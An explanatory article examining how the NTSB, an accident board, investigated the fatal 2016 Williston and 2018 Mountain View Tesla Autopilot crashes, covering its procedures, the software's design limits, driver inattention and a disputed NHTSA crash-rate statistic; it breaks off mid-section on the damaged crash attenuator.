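# The NTSB's Investigations of Tesla Autopilot and Uber Self-Driving Crashes as a Test of the Accident Board Model

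## What is the NTSB, and how does it investigate a road crash?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US government agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It has no power to regulate. Most of its cases involve aircraft, but it also investigates railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It investigated three fatal road crashes between 2016 and 2018 in which software was driving a car, partly or wholly. Some of that software had learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. In May 2016, a Tesla running its Autopilot system hit a truck near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and five days later another Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The three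 investigations were early tests of whether an accident board, a kind of body designed for aircraft and train accidents, can explain the failure of a system that contains machine learning.

### A board outside the regulator

Federal accident investigation began with aviation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the job to the Department of Commerce, and in 1940 it passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1967 Congress gathered the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB inside it. Because the department regulated transport, the board might have to fault its own parent department. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 Congress moved the board out, reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency.

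The President nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them to five-year terms. About 400 staff work under them. *NTSB Highway Investigations* (Collins, 2017) puts the highway office's total staff at 30, including writers and support staff.

A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates car safety. It is part of the Department of Transportation and writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding rules on how cars must be built and perform. Its Office of Defects Investigation examines models that may be unsafe, and if NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can force a recall. But many parts of a car have no standard. According to the NTSB's Williston report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), manufacturers usually design and test a new technology and decide when to sell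 it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. For example, electronic stability control, which reduces loss of traction, began to appear on new cars in the 1990s, but NHTSA did not require it on all new light vehicles until September 2011. NHTSA's main tool for regulating novel driving software is therefore the defect investigation, which takes place after the cars are on the road.

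The NTSB and NHTSA can examine the same crash and answer different questions. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked whether Tesla's systems had worked as designed, identified no defect and closed its investigation in January 2017. The NTSB continued for almost eight more months and asked whether the design had contributed to the crash.

### What the board can demand, and what courts cannot use

On paper, the board can compel a company to cooperate. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence. If someone disobeys, it can sue in a federal district court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The board's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), let investigators enter the property where an accident happened, take possession of wreckage and records, copy correspondence of any date and question anyone with relevant knowledge. Subpoenas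 can cover personal electronic devices. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it.

The NTSB's investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies. The U.S. Code makes an exception when the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, believes an accident may have been an intentional crime. In that case, the FBI takes the lead, though the board may continue its own inquiry.

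A company may label material it gives the board as a trade secret. The board can still publish that material if it needs it to support a key finding, a recommendation or the statement of cause, but it must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. This matters for cars whose behaviour depends on proprietary code, because an explanation is worth much less to outsiders if they cannot check it.

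Under section 1154(b) of the same title of the U.S. Code, Congress barred litigants from using any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over a matter that the report mentions. The investigation has no opposing sides, and its purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. Without the bar, an engineer who expected a jury to read the board's conclusions would have a reason to say as little as possible. The bar covers only the board's report, so a plaintiff can still seek the underlying facts by other means, and it does not apply to criminal charges. A company facing either kind of case therefore still has some reason to be cautious.

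### Which crashes the board takes up

The law requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving civil aircraft, but the board chooses which road accidents to investigate and prefers those that may provide new lessons. The NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety* lists automated vehicles among the office's interests, alongside bridge collapses, bus crashes with many casualties and collisions at railway crossings. Simon (2021), in the trade-magazine article *NTSB*, reported four questions that Rob Molloy, the office's director, said his staff ask before launching an investigation. They ask whether public interest is high and the board could help restore confidence, whether the crash might involve safety issues that nobody has addressed, whether the NTSB can make a difference or bring a perspective of its own, and whether it has the resources.

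The National Safety Council estimates that 42,060 people died in American road crashes in 2020. The NTSB has published two very different figures for the number of rail, road, sea and pipeline accidents it handles each year: about 60 in *The Investigative Process*, and about 500 in *The Party System*, a page it updated in March 2025. By either figure, the board investigates a tiny share of road crashes, and it chooses them because they are unusual. This is a sensible way to look for new hazards, but a poor way to find out how common a hazard is or whether cars with a new technology crash more often than cars without it.

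The board may also learn of a road crash late. Aircraft operators must by law notify it of accidents, but for highways, staff at a 24-hour operations centre watch the news for listed types of crash that the board is interested in, and partners in industry or government sometimes call. The NTSB learned the circumstances of the Williston crash only when NHTSA opened its defect investigation, more than seven weeks after the driver died.

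### From the launch to the public docket

*NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems* (Poland and Bruce, 2017) describes the procedure from inside the agency. A duty officer first calls the local police to confirm what happened. If managers decide to send a "go-team", it usually leaves within hours, before traffic and weather destroy the evidence. A senior investigator-in-charge leads the team, which may include specialists in human factors, vehicle performance, road design, recorders, injuries and crash reconstruction, depending on the crash. They stay for about a week, or up to two by Collins's estimate, and document the scene, often with laser scanners that produce a three-dimensional model of the road and the wreck.

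Each specialist chairs a working group, and most of the other members come from outside the board. Under this arrangement, called the party system, the NTSB admits organisations to the fact-finding because they know things its own staff do not. The investigator-in-charge may designate as a party any organisation whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified technical people. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to be a party. In a car crash, the parties often include the manufacturer and the police; at Williston they were Tesla and the Florida Highway Patrol.

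Membership comes with conditions:

- Parties may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
- They must promptly give the board whatever information they obtain in the investigation.
- They may not release that information before the board does, unless the investigator-in-charge approves. They may pass it to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem.
- A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and share the findings.

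The board can suspend or expel a party that withholds information or disrupts the work, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation.

The party system has a built-in conflict of interest, since a manufacturer helps to establish the facts about its own product. To limit this, the NTSB lets parties check the groups' factual reports for accuracy but excludes them from the analysis and from writing the final report. This safeguard depends on someone other than the manufacturer being able to tell when a fact is wrong or missing. The board's own materials laboratory can do that for a broken axle, but the safeguard is weaker when the data is in a format that only the manufacturer can decode.

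After the team leaves the scene, the groups may spend months on further work, such as testing undamaged vehicles of the same model, running simulations, and reading design drawings and maintenance records. The board may also hold a public hearing with sworn witnesses, which serves only to gather facts. The parties then review all the draft factual reports together, including those from groups they did not join. Once the reports are final, the board posts them in a public docket on its website.

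### From analysis to recommendations

Only NTSB staff write the analysis. Parties may submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, which also go into the docket. The board keeps the staff's separate analytical papers out of the docket because it regards them as the opinions of individuals. In a major case, the five members debate the draft report at a public meeting and vote separately on the conclusions, the probable cause and the recommendations. A member who disagrees can file a dissent. In lesser cases, the director of the relevant office can approve the report without a meeting.

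The probable cause is a short formal statement, usually with a list of contributing factors. Poland and Bruce recount two earlier cases that show its form and the board's previous experience with automation. In 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary one, and nine people died. Faulty track circuits had caused the automatic control system to stop detecting the stationary train. The board named as causes both this failure and the transit authority's failure to use, across its network, a test that would have found the fault. The contributing factors included the authority's lack of a safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits by which an organisation manages risk. In 2013 Asiana Flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco after its pilots unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The board put the crew's errors in the probable cause. It listed among the contributing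 factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. In both cases the machinery followed logic that engineers had specified in advance, so investigators could compare what it did with what its makers had intended.

The board may send recommendations to regulators, companies, states, trade associations or anyone else who could act. Each has a number, and staff track and classify the recipient's response. In 1995, for example, the board asked the Federal Communications Commission to allocate radio frequencies for collision warning systems. It numbered the request H-95-46, with H for highway, and in 1999 classified it "Closed—Acceptable Action". An open recommendation has a label such as "Open–Acceptable Response" or "Open–Unacceptable Response".

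The board cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. As of August 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 and counted 82 percent of the closed ones as implemented. That percentage somewhat overstates compliance because it excludes the roughly 2,800 recommendations that were still open, and recipients may never carry out some of those.

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation in 12 to 24 months, and the Williston investigation took 16. Since 2024 the board has had to explain the delay to Congress when a report is not complete two years after the accident, and to send an update every 90 days until it is.

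### The vocabulary of automated driving

SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The important boundary for these crashes is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 (partial automation) system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, within set conditions. Uber was testing a developmental ADS in Tempe, with a human operator in the driver's seat as a safeguard. A person was therefore supposed to be supervising the automation in all three cars.

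The set conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the engineers built the system. An ODD might consist of highways with on-ramps and no crossing traffic. Whether to prevent the software from running anywhere else is a separate design decision.

Many cars also have two simpler aids that work whether or not automation is steering. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an imminent frontal crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver does not react. The versions on sale in 2016 were designed mainly for crashes into the back of another vehicle.

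Finally, an event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of information around a crash, such as speed and braking. Federal rules do not require an EDR, but if a manufacturer installs one, they set the data format and ensure that investigators can obtain a tool to read it. The rules date from 2006, and the NTSB considers the 15 data items they define insufficient to determine even whether the driver or the software was in control.

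### Four tests

Poland and Bruce wrote that, because the board cannot regulate, its effectiveness rests on its reputation for thorough, accurate and independent investigations and for timely recommendations. That suggests four tests for the three cases. The first is whether investigators got the data they needed and could read it without relying on the company under investigation. The second is whether their explanation accounts for what the software did as well as what the people did. The third is whether the recommendations had any effect, which is harder to judge because a company or regulator that changes course after a report may have had other reasons. The fourth is whether the board works fast enough and covers enough crashes, since software on a car can change several times in the 16 months that one investigation takes, and the board has to judge a whole fleet from a handful of selected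 crashes.

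## What happened at Williston in 2016?

At 4:36 p.m. on Saturday, 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east in his 2015 Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, along US Highway 27A, a four-lane divided road in rural Florida. A truck pulling a refrigerated trailer came the other way and turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and went underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed Brown, who was 40. The car continued for about 910 feet, through a culvert and two wire fences, until it hit a utility pole and spun to a stop in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt.

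Neither Brown nor the car had braked or steered. The forward collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency braking did not engage.

Both drivers had time to see each other. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. The NTSB calculated a sight line of 1,132 feet, which a car at 74 mph covers in 10.4 seconds. A contractor for NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) went back to the site with a similar-sized car and a smaller truck and measured what each driver could see. By this stricter test, Brown had a full view of the truck and the intersection for about 7 seconds. If the truck had stopped in the median first, it would have taken at least 6.3 seconds to reach the point of impact, so it would have been moving towards Brown's lane for most of those 7 seconds.

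It is uncertain whether the truck stopped before turning. The truck driver refused to speak to the NTSB. He first told NHTSA's contractor that he had not seen the Tesla, and later that he had stopped, pulled out, seen the car come over the crest and thought he had time to finish the turn. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether he was impaired.

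### How Autopilot worked

Autopilot combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver chose and slowed behind a slower vehicle in the same lane. Autosteer kept the car in its lane, and the driver could switch it on whenever cruise control was running and the software detected lane markings. Brown's car received Autosteer as a software upgrade in October 2015. On the day of the crash, the car was running firmware version 7.1, which it had received over the air the month before, according to *Special Crash Investigations Program*, a presentation from NHTSA's crash investigation division (Herrera, 2018).

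The system depended on an attentive driver and measured attention mainly by the torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register. If the sensor detected nothing for long enough, the instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel". According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation, a chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. If the driver still did not respond within 5 seconds, the car gradually slowed in its lane.

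The wait before the first message was much longer. Above 45 mph, it ranged from 1 to 5 minutes and was longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 74 mph, a car covers more than six miles in 5 minutes. At 45 mph and below, the message appeared only when the car was cornering fairly hard. The type of road made no difference. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence, and a driver could do this any number of times. For comparison, the NTSB cited a United Nations rule for Europe, then about to take effect, that would require a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and deactivation after a minute.

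### Why the software allowed 90 mph

The NTSB divided Tesla's limits on Autopilot into two kinds. The software enforced the "hard" constraints. For example, Autopilot would not start unless the driver's seat belt was fastened. The "soft" constraints were instructions in the owner's manual and on the screen, which a driver could ignore.

Tesla's restriction on where to use Autosteer was a soft constraint. The manual said Autosteer was intended for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which have no cross traffic. US-27A, however, has intersections and private driveways. In the previous five years, there had been 84 crashes on the ten miles of road around the site, four of them fatal.

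The software instead classified roads by whether they had a centre divider, and used the result only to cap the cruising speed. It treated roads with a divider as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph on them. On roads without one, it allowed 5 mph above the speed limit. Where it could not detect the limit, it held the car to 45 mph. US-27A has a divider, so the software would have let Brown set the cruise control 25 mph above the legal limit on a road that did not fit the manual's description. Earlier in the trip he had used Autopilot on State Road 24, which has two lanes and no divider.

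Tesla was inconsistent about which roads were suitable. It told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A met that description at the crash site. But a divider protects a car only from oncoming traffic, not from traffic crossing the road, which Autopilot could not reliably detect. The NTSB thought a stricter limit was feasible because the car already used satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the road it was on.

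### The last 41 minutes

Brown set out from a job in Cedar Key 41 minutes before the crash, and Autopilot was active for 37 of those minutes. In that time the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest period between alerts without hands detected was nearly 6 minutes.

The car displayed the visual warning seven times, and six of those warnings progressed to the first chime. None reached the second chime. Brown therefore seems to have responded to each warning within seconds and then let go again. As far as the software could tell, he was complying. Each touch bought him another spell of hands-off driving, and nothing in firmware 7.1 penalised a driver for repeating the pattern. (Tesla changed this in version 8, which it released that September.)

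About 5 minutes before the crash, Brown set the cruise control to 65 mph. He then raised it three times, the last time to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The car traveled roughly 2.3 more miles at that speed, and its log contains no further input from him. For the last 1 minute 35 seconds, the car detected no vehicle ahead in its lane.

These figures, which the NTSB obtained through Tesla, show whether Brown was holding the wheel, not whether he was watching the road. A driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap, or hold the wheel while reading a phone. The better evidence of inattention is that he took no action to avoid a large truck in plain view. What he was doing instead is unknown. After reports that he had been watching a film, NHTSA's contractor found a laptop and a compatible mount in the car, but no portable DVD player or discs. The laptop no longer worked,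 and the contractor reached no conclusion about whether he had been watching a film.

### Why the silent safety systems had not malfunctioned

The warning and braking systems did not activate, but the NTSB did not treat this as a malfunction because Tesla had not designed them to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path.

NHTSA explained that the car had a camera and a radar, and both had to agree before it would brake by itself. A Mobileye chip classified objects in the camera's images using a large dataset of images of the backs of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that dataset. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across it. The makers of such systems kept the targets narrow partly to prevent cars from braking for things that were not threats.

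Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. An industry project for NHTSA had tested braking systems against crossing vehicles and reported in 2011 that they usually recognised the target very late or not at all. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers after the Williston crash, and none said that its systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing or turning in front of it.

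This evidence supports the conclusion that the car performed as its makers intended, but it does not fully explain why the car did not brake. According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the Tesla could also brake for an object that its camera could not classify, as long as both the camera and the radar detected it. The log showed no detection of any object, including the trailer across the lane, and the board did not establish which sensor had missed it or why. Tesla's first public explanation, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*, was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". That might explain a miss by the camera, but radar does not depend on contrast with the sky.

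After finding that nothing had malfunctioned, the NTSB turned from the sensors to the design as a whole. If a car cannot detect crossing traffic, its occupants depend on a driver who is watching or on software that does not run where traffic crosses. At Williston, the driver was not watching, and the software ran on a road with crossing traffic.

### Probable cause

The board adopted its report on 12 September 2017. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, Brown, "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The contributing factor was Autopilot's "operational design", which had allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

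The board's findings support "overreliance" less firmly than its statement of probable cause suggests. The board inferred overreliance, and a poor understanding of the system's limits, from how Brown had used Autopilot, but it also found that investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. Both findings can be true if overreliance explains why he felt free to stop watching and the unknown reason is whatever then occupied him. Still, the board was inferring a state of mind from steering torque and the choice of road. The evidence for the contributing factor is stronger because the alert timings and the missing road restriction were facts about the software that anyone could check without knowing what Brown was thinking.

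Christopher Hart, one of the four members who adopted the report, added a concurring statement, which Chairman Robert Sumwalt joined. Hart wrote that the aviation industry had often added automation early on simply "because we can", and that the Williston crash showed what happens when carmakers automate for the same reason without adequately considering the human. Hart argued that few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or test how far the car can go. The manual's wording was also ambiguous, since Tesla recommended Autosteer for "highways and limited access roads" and US-27A is arguably a highway. Hart also objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know that an autopilot still requires a pilot, but the public might conclude that it does everything.

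Finally, Hart criticized the last step in the alert sequence, in which the car stops in its lane. Other vehicles could run into a car stopped on a fast road, and Hart asked whether stopping was really better than letting the car continue with an unresponsive driver. Hart suggested that if a system has no "graceful exit" when things go wrong, perhaps its makers should avoid the situation entirely.

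At the public meeting, Sumwalt was blunter than the formal wording, saying "System safeguards were lacking," as quoted in Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). The board recommended, among other things, that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. Brown's family had said the day before that the car was not to blame, and that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements". Tesla answered that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and cited an earlier study from NHTSA's own inquiry into the crash.

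### NHTSA's parallel inquiry

NHTSA had opened that inquiry, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. It covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars, and the agency closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect.

Both agencies accepted that the equipment had worked as designed but judged the design differently. Under a 1975 court decision, a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a safety defect, so NHTSA also had to consider how inattentive drivers would use Autopilot. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" and wrote that manufacturers must design with the inattentive driver in mind. It ordered Tesla to explain what misuse its engineers had considered. They had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used the system on unsuitable roads. NHTSA noted that Autopilot would run on any type of road, but judged that Tesla's precautions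 appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk.

Eight months later the NTSB looked at largely the same design and concluded that its method of monitoring drivers was ineffective. The agencies reached different conclusions partly because they applied different standards. NHTSA was deciding whether to pursue a defect case that could end in a recall, while the board needed only to find that the design had contributed to one death. NHTSA also gave Tesla credit for the stricter warnings in version 8, which did not exist when Brown died. When it closed the case, NHTSA said it was not ruling out a defect, which left it free to return to the subject.

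### The disputed 40 percent

In the paragraph of its closing report that attracted the most attention, NHTSA wrote that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by "almost 40 percent" after Autosteer was installed. The agency based this on data from Tesla. According to BGR, the agency's chart showed the rate dropping from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles.

Even if the arithmetic was right, the figure did not show that Autosteer had prevented crashes. NHTSA explained in a footnote that it had counted all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. When Tesla cited the figure again after the Mountain View crash in March 2018, the agency said the comparison had been "cursory" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

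The arithmetic turned out to be doubtful too. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, requested the underlying data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The company sued and received the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against the agency's position. It published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

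To compare crash rates before and after installation, one must know each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. For most of the cars, NHTSA did not. These are the four main groups in the data, with airbag crashes and the miles that NHTSA counted:

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
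| Known only to lie between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a later reading available | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading, so assumed installed before sale | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles, which inflated the "before" rate. In the second group, it ignored the miles between the two readings, which were 2.6 times the miles it counted as "before". By a rough calculation, removing the 18 crashes lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 per million miles. If the ignored miles are also split evenly between the two periods, both rates are about 0.72 and the improvement disappears. The even split is only an assumption, but NHTSA's method in effect assumed that there were no miles between the readings.

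Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not establish that Autosteer made crashes more likely, because these cars were only 13 percent of the total and may not have been typical. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that, oddly, the cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, and it warned that even these data might not be accurate enough to measure Autosteer's effect. It criticised the design of the comparison because NHTSA had not asked for data on similar Teslas that never received Autopilot, which would have been a natural control group. It also cited separate insurance research in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims but no significant change in injury or property damage claims.

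So in September 2017 Tesla answered the board's criticism with a number that only the company and NHTSA could check at the time. The dispute also supports a finding in the NTSB's Williston report that measuring how such systems affect safety would require reliable figures for the miles people drive with them switched on.

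## What happened at Mountain View in 2018?

Six months after the NTSB adopted its Williston report, another driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot. At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, had dropped his son at preschool and was on his way to work in a 2017 Model X. He was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in the second lane from the left. The lane to his left was about to split off towards State Route 85. A gore, the paved triangle that widens between a highway and an exit ramp, separated the two lanes and ended at a concrete barrier.

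The car moved left into the gore and hit the crash attenuator, a collapsible metal cushion in front of the barrier, at 70.8 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the impact spun the car and tore off its front end, and two other cars then hit it. The high-voltage battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the flames reached him, but he died in hospital of blunt-force injuries.

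Unlike Brown at Williston, Huang was on a highway with ramps and no cross traffic, where Tesla's manual had said Autosteer was meant to be used, and nobody had pulled out in front of him. The NTSB therefore had to explain why the car left the lane it was supposed to stay in.

### The last ten seconds

The car's log survived on a memory card. The figures below come from *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies*, a set of slides by an NTSB official (Poland, 2022), and *Tesla crash*, an account of the board's findings (Wagman, 2020).

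| Time to impact | Distance to attenuator | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 748 ft | 64.3 mph | The car follows another vehicle, 84 ft ahead |
| 5.9 s | 560 ft | 64.1 mph | Autosteer steers 5.6 degrees left, towards the gore; the car detects no hands on the wheel from here on |
| About 5 s | – | – | Autosteer loses the lane lines and begins to follow lines leading left |
| 3.9 s | 375 ft | 61.9 mph | The car no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate |
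| About 3.5 s | – | – | Autosteer picks up a line on the right; the car is near the centre of the gore, tracking its two borders |
| 0 s | 0 ft | 70.8 mph | Impact |

Huang did not brake or steer away. The forward collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency braking did not engage.

Judged by steering wheel torque, which the car used to measure attention, Huang had been a fairly attentive driver. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes, and the sensor had registered torque for about two thirds of that time, compared with about 1 percent at Williston. The NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) put the hands-on time at 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash. He had received two warnings to hold the wheel, one with a chime, but both came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

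Six seconds without torque on the steering wheel was too short a time to trigger another warning, and it does not prove that the driver had let go. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars and often drove the same lane in his own Tesla, argued in *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out* (2020) that the sensor can confirm that hands are on the wheel but not that they are off, since a driver can hold the wheel without turning it.

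### Why the car steered left

Autosteer relied mainly on cameras to predict the car's path. The line between Huang's lane and the gore was badly worn, and in places "partially obliterated", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The line on the far side of the gore, next to the exit lane, was in much better condition. In Templeton's reconstruction, the software did not detect the worn line, treated the far one as the left edge of Huang's lane and followed it. When the worn line became clearer, the software treated it as the right edge, and so treated the gore as a lane even though its sides diverged and a concrete barrier stood at the end.

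This fits most of the log. However, the car began to steer left 5.9 seconds before the crash, and Autosteer was still tracking a line on each side until about 5 seconds before it. Either the 5-second figure is too approximate to rely on heavily, or the software was already tracking the wrong line on the left when the car began to turn.

The board's staff were not certain why Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane. At the public meeting on 25 February 2020, they said the cause was probably a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead, which may have blocked the camera's view of the markings. Images from the car might have shown the cause. An investigator and a recorder specialist took the Autopilot computer to Tesla and tried to extract the images with the company's engineers, but the crash had damaged the computer too badly. This account comes from live captions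 of the meeting, which a member of a Tesla owners' forum copied into the thread *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*. Chairman Robert Sumwalt said he mainly suspected the faded lines.

The NTSB formally found that the car left its lane because of limitations in the vision system's processing software. The finding does not specify how the software failed. Tesla's lawyers later gave a similar explanation in court documents, blaming a "faded and nearly obliterated" lane line, as The Washington Post (2024) reported. In the same case, Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak testified that the system was designed simply to follow clearly marked lines.

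Tesla's software changes after the crash offer some indirect evidence. Wagman lists two updates. One was meant to improve how the car recognizes worn markings and predicts the lane's path. The other was meant to warn the driver sooner if the car loses the lane lines while it detects no hands on the wheel. Tesla evidently considered both areas weak. One of the board's staff said that with the new warning, Tesla had tried to devise a fix for "this specific crash".

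### Why it sped up and did not brake

The acceleration can be explained without a separate malfunction. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, 10 mph above the limit, but the vehicle ahead was holding him to about 64. Once his car was in the gore, that vehicle was no longer in its path, so the cruise control began to return to the set speed, as it would have in any empty lane. Autosteer's error in treating the gore as a lane therefore also caused the car to accelerate, by 9 mph in the last four seconds.

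The car's collision warning and emergency braking systems might have prevented the crash, but the board found that they "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). NHTSA did not require them to do so, and it tested such systems only in a few situations, such as rear-end crashes at up to about 45 mph.

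Templeton suggests that the attenuator was hard for both the radar and the camera to recognise. Radar receives echoes from signs, barriers and bridges along a highway, and it was not precise enough to distinguish a barrier straight ahead from one just beside the lane. If the car braked for every echo, it would brake constantly. The camera had a clear view, but Tesla had presumably not trained its neural networks on crushed attenuators, and this one seemed to have lost its yellow and black markings. These are an informed outsider's inferences, not findings of the board. They resemble the explanation for the Williston crash, where the camera's training data consisted of images of the backs of vehicles.

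Templeton also argued that a detailed map could have helped, because lane lines fade but concrete barriers rarely move. The board's staff told the members that some other manufacturers used maps as a second check on the car's position.

### The driver's earlier trouble at the same spot

Huang had told his wife and his brother that Autopilot tended to steer towards this barrier on his way to work. Sumwalt told the meeting that, according to interviews with family and friends, it happened about seven times out of ten. He also cited a text message Huang sent a friend on 19 March, four days before he died, saying that Autopilot had almost led him into the median that morning.

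The car's records support at least part of this. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) reports that investigators reviewed 15 days of earlier logs, concentrating on Huang's morning commute, and found a matching event at about 9:31 a.m. on 27 February. Autosteer turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the gore. Huang's hands were on the wheel, and it turned slightly back two seconds later. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) mentions corrections on more than one trip. This is good evidence that the fault could recur, but it does not confirm the rate of seven in ten, which rests on the memories of people close to Huang, whose family was suing Tesla.

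It is less clear whether Tesla knew. Huang took the car to a service centre about two weeks before the crash because a navigation problem was interfering with the cruise control. Palo Alto Online (2020) reported that the adviser could not reproduce the problem and did not recall whether Huang had mentioned the gore.

Tesla used this history against Huang, saying in 2018 that he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that location and had engaged it there anyway. The history makes his inattention harder to understand, but it also shows that the system had made much the same error there at least once before and that an alert driver had corrected it. If a driver corrects an error in time, there is no crash to report, so the manufacturer may not learn of it. The staff said Tesla drivers could file a bug report by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and any driver can submit a complaint to NHTSA's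 public database. Board member Thomas Chapman doubted that most owners of such cars knew about the database.

### The phone

Huang was a keen gamer who also developed games. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, data from his iPhone showed that a strategy game, *Three Kingdoms*, was active and the frontmost application during the drive. The records could not show whether he was playing it when the car left its lane. Templeton noted that phones send data without anyone touching them. He added that people normally play this game with both hands, but the wheel sensor had detected Huang's hands for more than half of the last minute before the crash.

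The stronger evidence of distraction is that Huang did nothing for almost six seconds while his car left its lane and accelerated towards a barrier he had complained about. The board concluded from this and the phone data that a game had "likely" distracted him. Sumwalt left out "likely" when he addressed the public. The Almanac quoted him as saying, "He was playing a video game on his smartphone."

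### The broken attenuator

When a car hits a working attenuator of this type, the device telescopes backwards while a hydraulic cylinder and cable slow the car. The car stops over a longer distance, which reduces the force on its occupants. On the morning of Huang's crash, this attenuator was already collapsed because a Toyota Prius had hit it 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph.

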